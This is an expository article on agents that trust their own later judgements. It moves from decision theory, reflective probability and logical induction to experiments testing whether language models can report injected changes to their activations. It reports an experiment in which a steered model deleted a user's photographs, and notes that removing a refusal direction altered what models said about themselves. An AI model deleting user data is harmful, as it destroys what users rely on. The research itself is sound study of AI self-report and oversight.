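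Some agents would want to change how they make decisions. Suppose someone who can predict an agent perfectly tosses a fair coin. On heads, they ask the agent for $10. On tails, they pay the agent $100, but only if it would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth (100 − 10)/2 = $45 on average. Once the coin has landed on heads, paying only loses the agent $10, so an agent that updates its beliefs in the usual way will refuse. Before the toss, such an agent would want to rewrite itself so that it would pay.

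Demski and colleagues use *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent evaluates each possible response using the beliefs it had before it observed anything, so it pays the $10 and does not need to rewrite itself.

One of the two versions, UDT 1.1, chooses a complete policy, meaning a response to every possible observation, all at once. Its tiling theorem needs one assumption, that only the agent's outward behaviour affects its utility. For any policy in which the agent rewrites itself, there is then an equally good policy with the same behaviour and no rewriting, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because an agent that settles everything in one calculation never has to trust a later decision. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had required that a tiling result allow for successors whose choices the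 current agent can't predict.

UDT 1.0 chooses each response separately, so it has to estimate what it will do on other occasions and can fail to coordinate its choices. Suppose someone offers a UDT 1.0 agent a red and a green button twice, erases its memory of the first choice in between, and tells it which round it is in. The agent earns $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that it chooses red in the other round, it expects $4 from red (0.8 × $5) and $2 from green (0.2 × $10), so it chooses red. If it could also rewrite its response in the other round, it would choose green in both and expect $10. UDT 1.0 can therefore tile only where such coordination problems don't arise.

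The main theorem concerns an agent whose current options include forcing itself to take some action b later. The theorem has five assumptions.

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited self-modification | Each rewrite fixes exactly one other response, and can't make that response another rewrite |
| Fairness | Rewriting itself to do b later is worth the same as pretending to rewrite itself and then doing b anyway |
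| Faith in its own maximising | The agent expects at least as much from "whichever later action is best" as from the best action itself |
| Coordination | The agent is certain that the later action its rule selects is also the best one in combination with its best action now |
| Knowledge of its decision procedure | The agent is certain that it follows the UDT 1.0 rule, though it may not know which action the rule will select |

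Write U(...) for the utility the agent expects if the statement in the brackets is true. The proof is then a short chain:

```
U(rewrite myself to do b later)
  =  U(pretend to rewrite myself, and do b later)               fairness
  ≤  U(the best pair of actions, one for now and one for later)
  ≤  U(the best action now, and later whichever completes
       the best pair)                                           faith
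  =  U(the best action now, and later whatever my rule selects) coordination
  =  U(the best action now)                                     knowledge
```

In the last four lines, the current action is never a rewrite, so rewriting is at most as good as the best ordinary action. The theorem excludes only a strict preference for rewriting, so the agent might still rewrite itself if the two were equally good.

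The agent reaches this conclusion without knowing what it will do later, so the result meets Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's requirement. Its knowledge of its decision procedure is an accurate self-report about its own code, which a program can obtain by Kleene's or Smith's methods. The assumption about faith, which rules out doubt about the agent's later calculation, is much harder to justify. Suppose the agent does have such doubt. One later action is worth 10 and another 6, and the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that its later calculation will select the worse one. It then expects 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6 from leaving the decision until later, so it would rather commit to the better action now.

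Demski and colleagues compare the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and admit that it comes close to violating the requirement about unpredictable successors. The assumption is in effect a form of self-endorsement, taken as a premise. Löb's theorem shows that the boiler agent couldn't prove the endorsement it needed.

They call their results mathematical sketches. The proof also assumes that an agent can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities without contradicting itself. For an agent with limited computing power, they propose starting from logical induction, a method of assigning such probabilities and improving them over time.

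## Logical inductors, which assign probabilities to their own probabilities

A program can easily print a number that it uses as a probability, just as the direct reading prints a counter. Printing is not enough for the agents that Demski and colleagues study, because they also assign probabilities to statements about their own probabilities. Some of these statements refer to the probability that the agent assigns to the statement itself, and an agent that always knew its own probabilities exactly would contradict itself about such statements.

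### A liar sentence about one's own confidence

Write `P(φ)` for the probability that a reasoner assigns to the sentence φ. By filling a template with itself, as in a quine, we can build a sentence G that amounts to "my probability for this sentence is below one half":

```
G is true exactly when P(G) < 1/2
```

Suppose the reasoner knows its own probabilities exactly, so that whenever P(φ) equals some number x, it is certain that P(φ) = x. Suppose it also follows the ordinary rules of probability, and is therefore certain of whatever follows from its certainties. Let G be the sentence "P(G) is below one half." If P(G) is 0.3, the reasoner is certain that P(G) is below one half, and therefore certain of G, so P(G) should be 1 rather than 0.3.

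| If P(G) is | The reasoner is certain that G is | So P(G) must be |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | 1 |
| 0.3 | true | 1 |
| 0.5 | false | 0 |
| 0.8 | false | 0 |
| 1 | false | 0 |

If P(G) is below one half, it should be 1, and otherwise it should be 0, so no value is consistent. Better access to memory wouldn't help, because even if the reasoner could read P(G) perfectly, being certain of the reading would change what P(G) should be.

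Truth has the same problem. Alfred Tarski proved in 1936 that no sufficiently expressive language can define which of its own sentences are true. *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper*, a 2013 announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes two common responses. One is to discuss each language's truths only in a further language. The other is to leave some sentences neither true nor false, but then many ordinary statements involving self-reference also lose their truth values. *How to express self-referential probability* combines probability with a truth predicate and argues that a rule such as "if my probability is at least x, I am certain that it is" should apply when the claim about the probability counts as true.

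### Certainty within any margin

The paper that MIRI announced, by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, keeps a single language and gives up exactness instead. It requires the following for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b:

```
if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1
```

A reasoner that assigns 0.7 to rain must be certain that this probability is between 0.69 and 0.71, and even between 0.699999 and 0.700001, but it doesn't have to be certain that the probability is exactly 0.7.

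For G, a value of 0.3 still fails, because the reasoner would be certain that P(G) was between 0.2 and 0.4 and would therefore be certain of G. A value of 0.8 fails similarly, because the reasoner would be certain that G was false. But if P(G) is 0.5, the reasoner is certain only that P(G) lies in intervals that extend to both sides of 0.5. It can then assign probability 0.5 to P(G) being very slightly below 0.5. Since G is the statement that P(G) is below 0.5, P(G) = 0.5 is consistent.

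Yudkowsky's post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* gives a version of the self-referential statement addressed to a person: "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." The best reply is a probability almost exactly equal to 30%, with about a 30% chance of being slightly below it and a 70% chance of being slightly above.

The condition runs in one direction only, and a commenter on the post asked whether a reasoner could satisfy it trivially by being certain of every statement about its own probabilities. One of the paper's authors replied that it could not, because "P(φ) is below 0.5" and "P(φ) is above 0.5" contradict each other. The condition also implies a partial converse:

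```
if P("a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b") > 0, then a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b
```

The reasoner therefore assigns zero probability to a claim that is wrong about P(φ) by any definite amount. The author compared the remaining error to the rounding of decimal numbers in computers, where programmers already avoid testing for exact equality.

### Why such a reasoner exists

The condition has to hold for every sentence at once, including sentences that mention P. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* sketches the proof that some reasoner satisfies it:

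1. Take all the ways of assigning probabilities that obey the ordinary rules and give probability 1 to the chosen axioms.
2. For each such assignment P, list every true statement of the form "a < P(φ) < b".
3. Let f(P) be the set of assignments that are certain of everything on P's list.
4. Find an assignment P that belongs to its own set f(P). It is certain of everything on its own list, so it meets the condition.

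Step 4 uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees such a P if the space of assignments and the sets f(P) have suitable shapes. We can see how this works by following only the probability of G.

| P(G) | Probabilities of G allowed in f(P) |
|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | 1 only |
| Exactly 1/2 | Anything from 0 to 1 |
| Above 1/2 | 0 only |

On a graph, the allowed values form a line at height 1 that drops vertically at one half and continues at height 0. The vertical part crosses the diagonal at one half, where the old and new probabilities are equal. Exact self-knowledge would allow only 0 when P(G) is one half, so the graph would jump over the diagonal without touching it.

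The proof shows that such a reasoner exists but not how to compute its probabilities. The reasoner also can't be certain of the general statement that it meets the condition, because that would lead to a contradiction. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves the stronger result that the reasoner can't assign any positive probability to the combined claim that it follows the rules of probability and satisfies an internal version of the condition. The reasoner's self-reports are accurate, but the assurance that they are has to come from outside it, as it does for the proof-based agents that Löb's theorem constrains.

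Even an infinitesimal error can affect a decision. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post describes an agent that can take 5 points or a gamble that pays 10 points unless a sentence H is true, where H amounts to "my probability for this sentence is below 0.1". The agent assigns H a probability of 0.1, which makes the gamble worth 9 points. But it values each option by supposing that it will choose that option. If it gives gambling only an infinitesimal probability, the condition doesn't fix how likely H is in the cases where it gambles. The agent could assign H a probability of 0.6 in those cases, value the gamble at 4 points, and take the 5, as it expected to.

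### Reflective oracles

*Reflective Oracles* (2015) applies the same fixed-point theorem to programs that can query an oracle about themselves. A *reflective oracle* is an imaginary device that takes a program M and a number p, and answers whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. M may itself query the oracle. If M always outputs 0 or 1, the oracle must answer yes when the probability is above p and no when it is below. When the probability equals p, the oracle may answer at random.

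A program can ask the oracle whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. As with SPITE, any definite answer is wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and at that probability the oracle may answer at random.

No ordinary program can answer every such question. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) restates the existence proof and applies the idea to players who must predict one another. "Limit-computable" means that a program can make a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, although it may not indicate when it has settled.

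### A market in sentences

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues found an algorithm that a computer can in principle run to assign probabilities to sentences, including sentences about the algorithm itself. They wanted to handle uncertainty about facts that follow from what a reasoner already knows, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this uncertainty, because it requires a reasoner to be at least as sure of a theorem as of the axioms that imply it. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, presents the method as one way for an agent to judge what an unfamiliar program will do before the agent has a proof.

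The algorithm treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. The price on day n, written `P_n(φ)`, is the reasoner's probability for φ that day. A slow process of deduction reveals theorems. For instance, by day n it might have revealed every theorem that Peano arithmetic can prove in at most n characters.

Traders buy and sell at these prices. A trader is *efficient* if the time it needs to compute its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. It *exploits* the market if, across the outcomes that deduction has not yet ruled out, its possible losses stay limited while its possible gains grow without limit. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked $4.50 over the first nine days. From then on, every share is worth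 $1, so each purchase brings a sure profit of 50 cents.

A *logical inductor* is a market that no efficient trader can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm builds one by combining more and more traders, each with a limited budget, into a single trader. On each day n, the algorithm searches for prices at which this combined trader can gain at most 1/2^n dollars, whatever turns out to be true. The combined trader's total gain therefore stays below $1.

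The search is circular because prices and trades depend on each other. Garrabrant and colleagues ensure that suitable prices exist by requiring each strategy to be continuous, which means that a small change in price never causes a sudden jump in the number of shares traded. For example, if a trader buys 2 shares at 30 cents, trades none at 50 cents and sells 1 at 60 cents, the market can settle at 50 cents. But if a trader always bought one share of the liar-type sentence below 50 cents and sold one at 50 cents or above, it would trade at every price. Because the strategies are continuous, Garrabrant and colleagues can use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a relative of Kakutani's, to show that the algorithm can always find prices that are close enough.

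### Accurate reports about today's prices

The algorithm is a program, so a sentence such as "my probability for φ on day n is above 0.7" is a statement about a computation. The introspection theorem covers sequences with one sentence per day, provided an efficient program can generate them. For any margins δ_n that an efficient program can generate and that shrink to zero, there are errors ε_n that also shrink to zero, such that

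```
if a + δ_n < P_n(φ_n) < b − δ_n,
    then P_n("a < P_n(φ_n) < b") > 1 − ε_n

if P_n(φ_n) ≤ a − δ_n  or  P_n(φ_n) ≥ b + δ_n,
    then P_n("a < P_n(φ_n) < b") < ε_n
```

Let φ_n be "the nth digit of π is a 7". If no efficient method can predict the digits, the inductor's probability for φ_n approaches 0.1. The inductor eventually becomes nearly certain that this probability is between 0.05 and 0.15, and nearly certain that it is not between 0.3 and 0.4. A system that assigned high probability to every statement about itself would satisfy the first half of the theorem but not the second. Together, the two halves make the inductor's reports follow its actual probabilities, as grounded reports should.

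The theorem promises nothing about a price that is very close to a or b. The liar-type sentence needs this gap. Let G_n be true exactly when P_n(G_n) < 1/2. The paradox resistance theorem is then

```
P_n(G_n) approaches 1/2 as n grows
```

Suppose instead that the price of G_n was 45 cents or less on infinitely many days. G_n would be true on each of those days, and anyone could eventually prove it by running the algorithm and checking the price. A trader could buy a share at 45 cents, wait for the proof, make 55 cents and repeat. If the price was 55 cents or more on infinitely many days, G_n would be false on those days, and a trader could profit by selling. The same argument works for any fixed gap from 50 cents, so the gap has to shrink to zero.

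Each day's price is still a definite number. G_n is true if the price is 0.4999998 and false if it is 0.5000001. Over time, the fraction of true sentences keeps returning close to one half, and no efficient trader can find a pattern that predicts which ones are true. Someone with enough computing power can calculate a day's price precisely and determine whether that day's sentence is true, as can the inductor itself on a later day.

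### Trusting later judgements

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a self-trust theorem. Roughly, an inductor's current probability for φ, conditional on its later assigning φ a probability above p, is at least p. For example, it may currently assign φ a low probability, but its probability for φ conditional on later assigning φ more than 0.95 is at least 0.95.

The precise version replaces "above p" with a sliding scale. Let S be 0 if the later probability is at most p, 1 if it is clearly above p, and something in between if it is only slightly above. Count φ_n as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, and write E_n for the average that the inductor expects on day n. Then

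```
E_n(φ_n × S) ≥ p × E_n(S) − (an error that shrinks to zero)
```

The sliding scale matters when φ_n claims that its own later probability will be below 0.5. If that probability turns out to be exactly 0.5, φ_n is false, so an inductor that assumes this outcome should disagree with its later judgement, and it does by assigning φ_n a probability near 0. But if it assumes only that the later probability will be extremely close to 0.5, it assigns φ_n about 0.5.

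An inductor can endorse its own later probabilities in advance, whereas the boiler agent could not endorse proofs its successor had yet to find. The inductor trusts Peano arithmetic in a similar way. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor eventually becomes nearly certain at each step n that no proof of at most f(n) characters leads to a contradiction. But its probability that no proof of any length does so never approaches 1, because the axioms don't settle whether Peano arithmetic is consistent.

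### What a listener can rely on

These theorems give little help to a listener who receives a report on a particular day. If someone replaced the first million days of prices with nonsense, the market would still be a logical inductor, because a trader could make only a limited profit from those days. The guarantee also depends on a pattern, and Garrabrant and colleagues say it is hard to know whether the inductor will be right about one particular sentence on one particular day.

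They also prove that no program can calculate how long to wait for any given theorem's price to get close to $1. Suppose a program could name, for any sentence and margin, a day after which the price must be within that margin of $1 if the sentence is a theorem. We could then decide whether any sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while watching for a price that falls outside some margin after the day named for it. One of the two searches would always succeed, because the price of a sentence that isn't a theorem stays some distance below $1 in the long run. But no program can decide which sentences are theorems.

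This result doesn't rule out a useful bound for reports about the current price, which anyone can check by running the algorithm. But the introspection theorem guarantees only that suitable errors ε_n exist and gives no formula for them. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical. It finds each day's prices by trying possible sets of prices one by one.

The wait also matters for the agents that Demski and colleagues study. Their proof assumes that an agent already trusts its later calculation when it decides whether to rewrite itself. Logical induction gives a reason for that trust only in the limit, but the agent may have to decide sooner, for example on day 12.

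The theorems also don't apply to every system that outputs probabilities. For example, nobody has shown that the confidence a language model expresses in words meets the market criterion.

Even a mature inductor's introspection covers its probabilities but not how it computes them. It can report that its probability for φ is about 0.1, but the theorem doesn't cover which traders moved the price there or how the search found it. The algorithm passes the prices to the traders as data, but not the budgets or the search, so in Smith's terms it reifies the prices and absorbs the rest. The inductor can still assign probabilities to statements about its own search, as it can for any other program, but it has to infer the answers from the program's text and the theorems revealed so far.

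## Language models asked whether their activations were changed

Unlike the algorithm behind a logical inductor, a language model has no built-in step that turns part of its state into data, so whether it can report on that state depends on what training happened to produce.

A language model splits text into tokens and predicts which token comes next. Most current models are *transformers*, which process each token through a stack of layers. A token enters the stack as a list of numbers, and each layer calculates something from the list and adds the result to it. These numbers are the model's *activations*. The model computes them anew for each text, using weights that stay fixed after training. OLMo 3 32B, a model whose developers publish its weights from every stage of training, has 64 layers and a list of 5,120 numbers for each token.

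Each layer receives the list of activations that the layer below produced for the same token. A mechanism called *attention* also brings in activations from earlier tokens. Information moves only upwards within the model, so what layer 40 computes for one token can affect layers 41 to 64 for later tokens, but it can reach layer 10 only if the model outputs it as text and then takes that text as input.

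A transformer therefore always works with its own earlier state but never receives a description of it. A 3-Lisp program gets named variables, whereas a layer of OLMo gets 5,120 unlabelled numbers, and no layer gets the weights as data. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) draw the same contrast with reflective languages in *Can LLMs Introspect?* Since every transformer uses its activations, they consider the open question to be whether it also represents those activations as its own states.

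### Putting a known state into a model

To find out whether a report is grounded, an experimenter can change the state and see whether the report changes, as in the test that sets the counter to 20. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, does this with *concept injection*. To get a vector for the concept of bread, he records a model's activations just before it answers "Tell me about bread", and subtracts the average for other words. He then adds a multiple of this vector to the activations at one layer while the model works on a different text:

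```
new activations = old activations + strength × concept vector
```

If a token had only three activations, (2, 0, 1), injecting the vector (0, 1, 1) at strength 2 would change them to (2, 2, 3). The text stays the same, so it contains no evidence of the injection.

In the prompt, Lindsey tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into it, then asks whether it detects one and what the thought is about. Lindsey counts an answer as introspective only if it meets four criteria. The first two are accuracy and grounding, in the senses used so far.

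*Internality* means that the state must not influence the report through the model's earlier output. After one injection of "amphitheaters", a model denied detecting anything, used the word where it made no sense, and then reported an injected thought. Anyone reading the answer could have drawn the same conclusion from the misplaced word.

*Metacognitive representation* means that the model must register something about its state before putting it into words. If an injection makes the word "love" more likely, a model that begins its answer with "I am thinking about" may add "love" simply because the word is likely. Lindsey therefore asks the model whether it detects an injection, because making "love" more likely doesn't by itself produce a "yes". He regards this as indirect evidence and doesn't claim to have found the representation itself.

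He tested nine Claude models on 50 concepts. A trial counted as a success if the model stayed coherent and answered yes before naming the concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, roughly two thirds of the way up. No model reported an injection in 100 trials without one. The models usually didn't report weak injections, and strong ones made them write about the concept. After a strong injection of "dust", for example, a model described a faint speck of dust.

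These rates make a "yes" far more informative than a "no". Suppose a researcher injects a concept in 50 of 100 trials, and the model answers "yes" in 10 of those and in none of the others. All 10 yeses are correct, but 40 of the 90 noes are wrong, so after a "no" the chance of an injection is still 44%.

A "yes" is hard to rely on if injections are rare. A model with a 3% false-alarm rate has about a 5% chance of producing no false alarms in 100 trials. If someone injected a concept into one conversation in 1,000, and the model detected 20% of these injections, it would give about 20 correct yeses and 3,000 false ones in 100,000 conversations.

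### Reports at chance

In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) ran a larger test on eight models with public weights, ranging in size from 0.5 billion to 15 billion weights. While a model worked on ordinary test questions, Ferrara zeroed, rescaled, added noise to or replaced some of its activations, then asked whether its computation had changed. For comparison, Ferrara included *sham runs*, which put the same questions to the model without altering anything. Sham runs expose a model that always answers yes, because it is wrong on every one of them even though it catches every alteration.

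*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a model's report points more strongly to a change in a randomly chosen altered run than in a randomly chosen sham run, with ties counting as half. For example, if a model rates the chance of a change at 0.9 and 0.4 in two altered runs, and at 0.5 and 0.1 in two sham runs, the altered run has the higher rating in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Perfect reports score 1, while guessing or always giving the same answer scores 0.5.

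Ferrara made more than 78,000 measurements. The largest set, 11,216 pairs of altered and sham runs from Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, gave an AUROC of 0.5007. The data rule out an advantage over guessing of more than 0.15 percentage points. The two models reached this result in opposite ways. In a smaller comparison, Qwen always answered that nothing had changed, while Mistral reported a change in 95% of altered runs and 90% of sham runs.

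There is less evidence on the other six models. The comparison of all eight had only 508 usable pairs, partly because some models often failed to answer in the required format. Its pooled result was also at chance.

Ferrara's result doesn't contradict Lindsey's. The models Ferrara tested are probably much smaller than Claude Opus, and zeroing or rescaling activations doesn't add a concept that the model could name. Lindsey also found that random vectors had to be several times stronger than concept vectors before Opus 4.1 reported any, and it then reported only 9 in 100.

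### Information that does not reach the answer

Ferrara used *linear probes* to check whether the alterations left any trace for the models to report. A linear probe is a classifier, trained separately from the model, that multiplies each activation by a fixed number, adds the results and compares the sum with a threshold. The probes distinguished altered runs from sham runs with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen and 75.0% in Mistral. Guessing would give 50%. Probes that read later layers made no errors on 48 new runs.

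Ferrara also *fine-tuned* (trained further) a copy of Qwen on 400 altered runs and 400 sham runs. The copy then correctly classified all 100 new altered runs and all 100 new sham runs. The original Qwen's problem was therefore in the path from its activations to its answer, since the signal was present and the test was sensitive enough.

Qwen also had to state how confident it was in its answer that nothing had changed. Its average confidence was 0.86 in sham runs and 0.62 in altered runs, so its confidence gave some information about whether its activations had been changed. Using confidence alone to tell the two kinds of run apart gave an AUROC of 0.647.

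A fairer test might use a state that has meaning for the model and affects its behavior. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) injected a "pain direction", a vector that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of sadness, fear and other states. The name describes the texts used to derive the vector and doesn't imply that the model feels anything. When Qwen2.5-32B had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in at least 80% of trials with the pain direction and at most 29% with a sadness direction.

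Yet when Ferrara asked the model what had changed, it never chose pain in 2,880 trials, although pain was one of five options. A probe could still tell pain from sadness almost perfectly. Three smaller set-ups with 7 or 8 billion weights gave similar results. Since an injection also changes what a model writes, Ferrara showed each model its altered text without the injection and compared its reports with and without it. Re-applying the injection added less than 2.5 percentage points to the rate of correct reports in 106 of 108 conditions.

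In these trials, Ferrara switched the injection off before the model answered, which might explain why the models did not mention pain. But when he left it on at about the strength used in earlier research, models named pain in at most 1.9% of trials. With stronger injections, they mentioned pain more often, but almost as often when describing a neutral passage by someone else as when describing themselves. For sadness and fear, the model named the injected emotion more often about itself than about the passage in 6 of 20 comparisons, by 2 to 30 percentage points.

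A successful probe is weaker evidence than it may seem. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, altered its activations on one of them, and asked it which sentence was affected. They compared its answers with a probe's at different stages of training. Random guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
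|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 37.2% | not reported |
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The probe did better than chance even when the model's weights were random and untrained. A transformer passes information from one token to the next whatever its weights are, so an alteration leaves traces that a classifier can learn to recognise from labelled examples. A probe's success therefore shows that a trace exists, but it doesn't show that the model can use it.

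Accuracy also depends on the layer where the injection is made. The released OLMo model answered correctly in 89.6% of trials when Rubin and colleagues altered the lowest layer, but in only 37.7% when they altered layer 6. A poor result at one layer therefore doesn't show that a model is generally unable to report changes. Ferrara partly addressed this by testing three models at six depths, from layer 8 to layer 31, and found reports at chance throughout.

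### Noticing a change without knowing what it was

A model might detect that its activations were changed without having access to the content of the change. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer for each task, Qwen detected 53.9% of injections but named the concept in only 13.9% of trials. Neither model gave a false alarm, although the researchers ran only 30 trials without an injection on Qwen and 50 on Llama.

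When Qwen named a wrong concept, it was "apple" 74.8% of the time, and "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever concept was injected. If the models could partly read the injected concept, their mistakes should have been related to it, for example "cake" for "bread".

Three further experiments separated detecting an injection from naming it:

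- Before the question, the researchers made the model's acknowledgement read "Bread." instead of "Ok." This raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points, but detection by no more than 11.4.
- When they stopped the injection just before Qwen's answer began, detection hardly changed. For injections in the upper half of the model, however, Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often.
- Qwen's wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into an answer. Correct ones came later, after 15 to 43 words on average, depending on the layer.

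The results suggest that the model detects the injection early, and that the continuing injection then makes the correct word more likely to appear in the answer, much as in Lindsey's "love" example. In the report "I detect an injected thought about apples", "I detect an injected thought" may be accurate and grounded in the model's state while "about apples" is a default guess. Even when the model names the concept correctly, this may be due more to the injection's effect on the output than to the model reading its own state.

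Strong injections also made Qwen more likely to answer yes in general. At one setting, it reported a feeling of having hands in 29% of trials and agreed in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it reported an injection into another model as often as one into itself. Lindsey found no such increase when he asked Opus 4.1 unrelated questions, but his questions were less similar to the injection prompt. Lederman and Mahowald therefore base their case on layers where Qwen answered yes more often about an injection into itself than to any of their control questions.

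They still call the remaining effect introspection. They compare it to the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson's theory of human self-knowledge, in which people notice that something has happened in their minds and then make up a plausible account of what it was.

### An altered state or an unusual one?

Singh and colleagues set a higher standard, with two conditions that a test of introspection has to meet. One is *privileged access*, which means the answer must depend on information that an observer of the model's input doesn't have. Some earlier experiments don't meet this condition. In one, models learned from examples to predict labels that researchers had calculated from the models' own activations. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the individual words of the input, and it did at least as well without access to those activations.

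Concept injection passes this test, because the text is the same with and without an injection. The other condition is that the model represents its state as its own. In Lindsey's trials, "my activations were altered" and "my state is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials, so we can't tell from his results which one the model detects.

To separate them, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they changed only the text and left the activations alone. They told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had detected real injections with few false alarms, often reported an injection in these trials too.

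That result alone is weak evidence, because a model that detected the strange instruction had no better way to report it. A repeat of the experiment therefore offered three options: a change to the text, a change to the activations, or neither. Llama performed near chance and mostly chose a change to the activations, while Qwen mostly chose neither. Gemma 3 27B also failed to distinguish the two kinds of change.

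The models may have read their state correctly but applied the wrong concept to it. They had the concept of an injected thought only because the prompt supplied it. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the injection. Singh's result also limits how much a listener can conclude from the absence of false alarms. False alarms were absent in trials with ordinary text, but other kinds of text may produce them, at least in the models that Singh and colleagues tested.

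*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* answers that noticing an anomaly can also be introspection. It adopts Lindsey's criteria, under which detecting an internal change counts as introspection if the model's report is grounded in that change, doesn't rely on the model reading its own output, and isn't a direct translation of the change into words.

Singh and colleagues answer this kind of argument by imagining a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations are unusually large. The rule could detect injections reliably without representing anything as its own state. They would want evidence that a model's internal signal responds to many kinds of abnormality, that it tracks the abnormality itself rather than a side effect, and that the model also uses it for other purposes, such as hedging an answer.

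Much of this disagreement is about the word "introspection". A listener who only wants to know whether someone altered the activations could rely on the imagined rule if nothing else makes activations large. To find out what else might trigger a real model's report, researchers have to trace how the model produces it.

### How a change becomes an answer

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), including Lindsey, traced how Gemma 3 27B, a 62-layer model from Google, detects injections. They used a second network to break the model's activity into *features*, patterns that often correspond to a recognisable topic or kind of text. An injection at layer 37 has the following effects.

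1. In the layers just above, it activates some of several hundred thousand "evidence carriers". Each of these features responds to changes in particular directions.
2. The evidence carriers suppress "gate" features, which lie mostly at layer 45 and above.
3. The gates normally push the model towards answering "No". When enough of them go quiet, the model can report an injection.

To check this, the researchers reset the 200 strongest gates to the values they have without an injection, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' values from an injected run into an ordinary one, the model reported an injection in up to 25.1% of trials. The gates are therefore a large part of the mechanism but not all of it.

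The circuit answers the objection that the injections in Lindsey's experiment merely pushed models towards "yes". If they did, resetting the features that promote "yes" should matter, but it made no real difference. Opposite vectors should also have opposite effects, yet for 23.3% of the pairs of easily detected concepts, the model reported an injection whether the researchers added the first vector minus the second or the second minus the first. The circuit also fits Lederman and Mahowald's results, since the model names concepts in later layers, using largely different mechanisms than it uses to detect injections.

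The model answers "No" by default, which explains why false alarms are rare and missed injections are common. It acquires this default after its main training. The base version of Gemma reported an injection in 42.3% of trials without one, and about as often in trials with one. Macar and colleagues compared published versions of another OLMo model and found that the ability to detect injections appears with *direct preference optimisation*, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely than the worse one. Training on good answers alone did not produce this ability.

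Later training also seems to hide some of the ability by teaching models to deny having thoughts. Researchers can largely stop a model from refusing requests by removing a single direction from its activations. When Macar and colleagues did this to Gemma, detection of fairly weak injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. They also trained one fixed vector and added it to Gemma's activations in every trial, which raised detection of new concepts by 74.7 percentage points without any false alarms. A model's "no" may therefore depend more on how its developers trained it to answer than on what its activations contain. A strong default toward "no" might also explain why Qwen always told Ferrara that nothing had changed.

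The OLMo base model that located altered sentences had no such training, but it also did not have to decide whether any sentence had been altered. Rubin told it that at least one might have been and asked which.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* tests in a single task whether a model can tell that a concept was injected and where. The prompt lists ten labelled tokens, and the researchers inject a concept at one of them or at none. The model must output the right label or "none". The researchers score only the first token of the answer, so the model can't learn anything from its own words.

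| Model | Correct position, with injection | Correct "none", without injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Choosing one of the ten positions at random would be right 10% of the time. These figures are averages over six ways of labelling the tokens, and they cover only concepts that had done well in earlier trials. The averages include some poor results. For example, when the labels were digits in random order, Llama named a position in 87% of the trials without an injection.

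The answers depend on two groups of *attention heads*, the units that select which earlier tokens to take information from. In the middle layers, 32 "gate heads" influence whether the model reports a position. In a later layer, one or two "router heads" influence which position it reports. To separate the two roles, the researchers combined outputs from different runs. For example, they could take the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at position 3 and the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at position 7. Across all such combinations, the model named the router heads' position in 38–40% of trials and the gate heads' position in 3–5%.

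Macar and colleagues, by contrast, found that disabling whole layers of attention barely affected detection. The tasks probably explain the difference. To name a position, the model has to carry information from an earlier token to the end of the prompt, which only attention can do.

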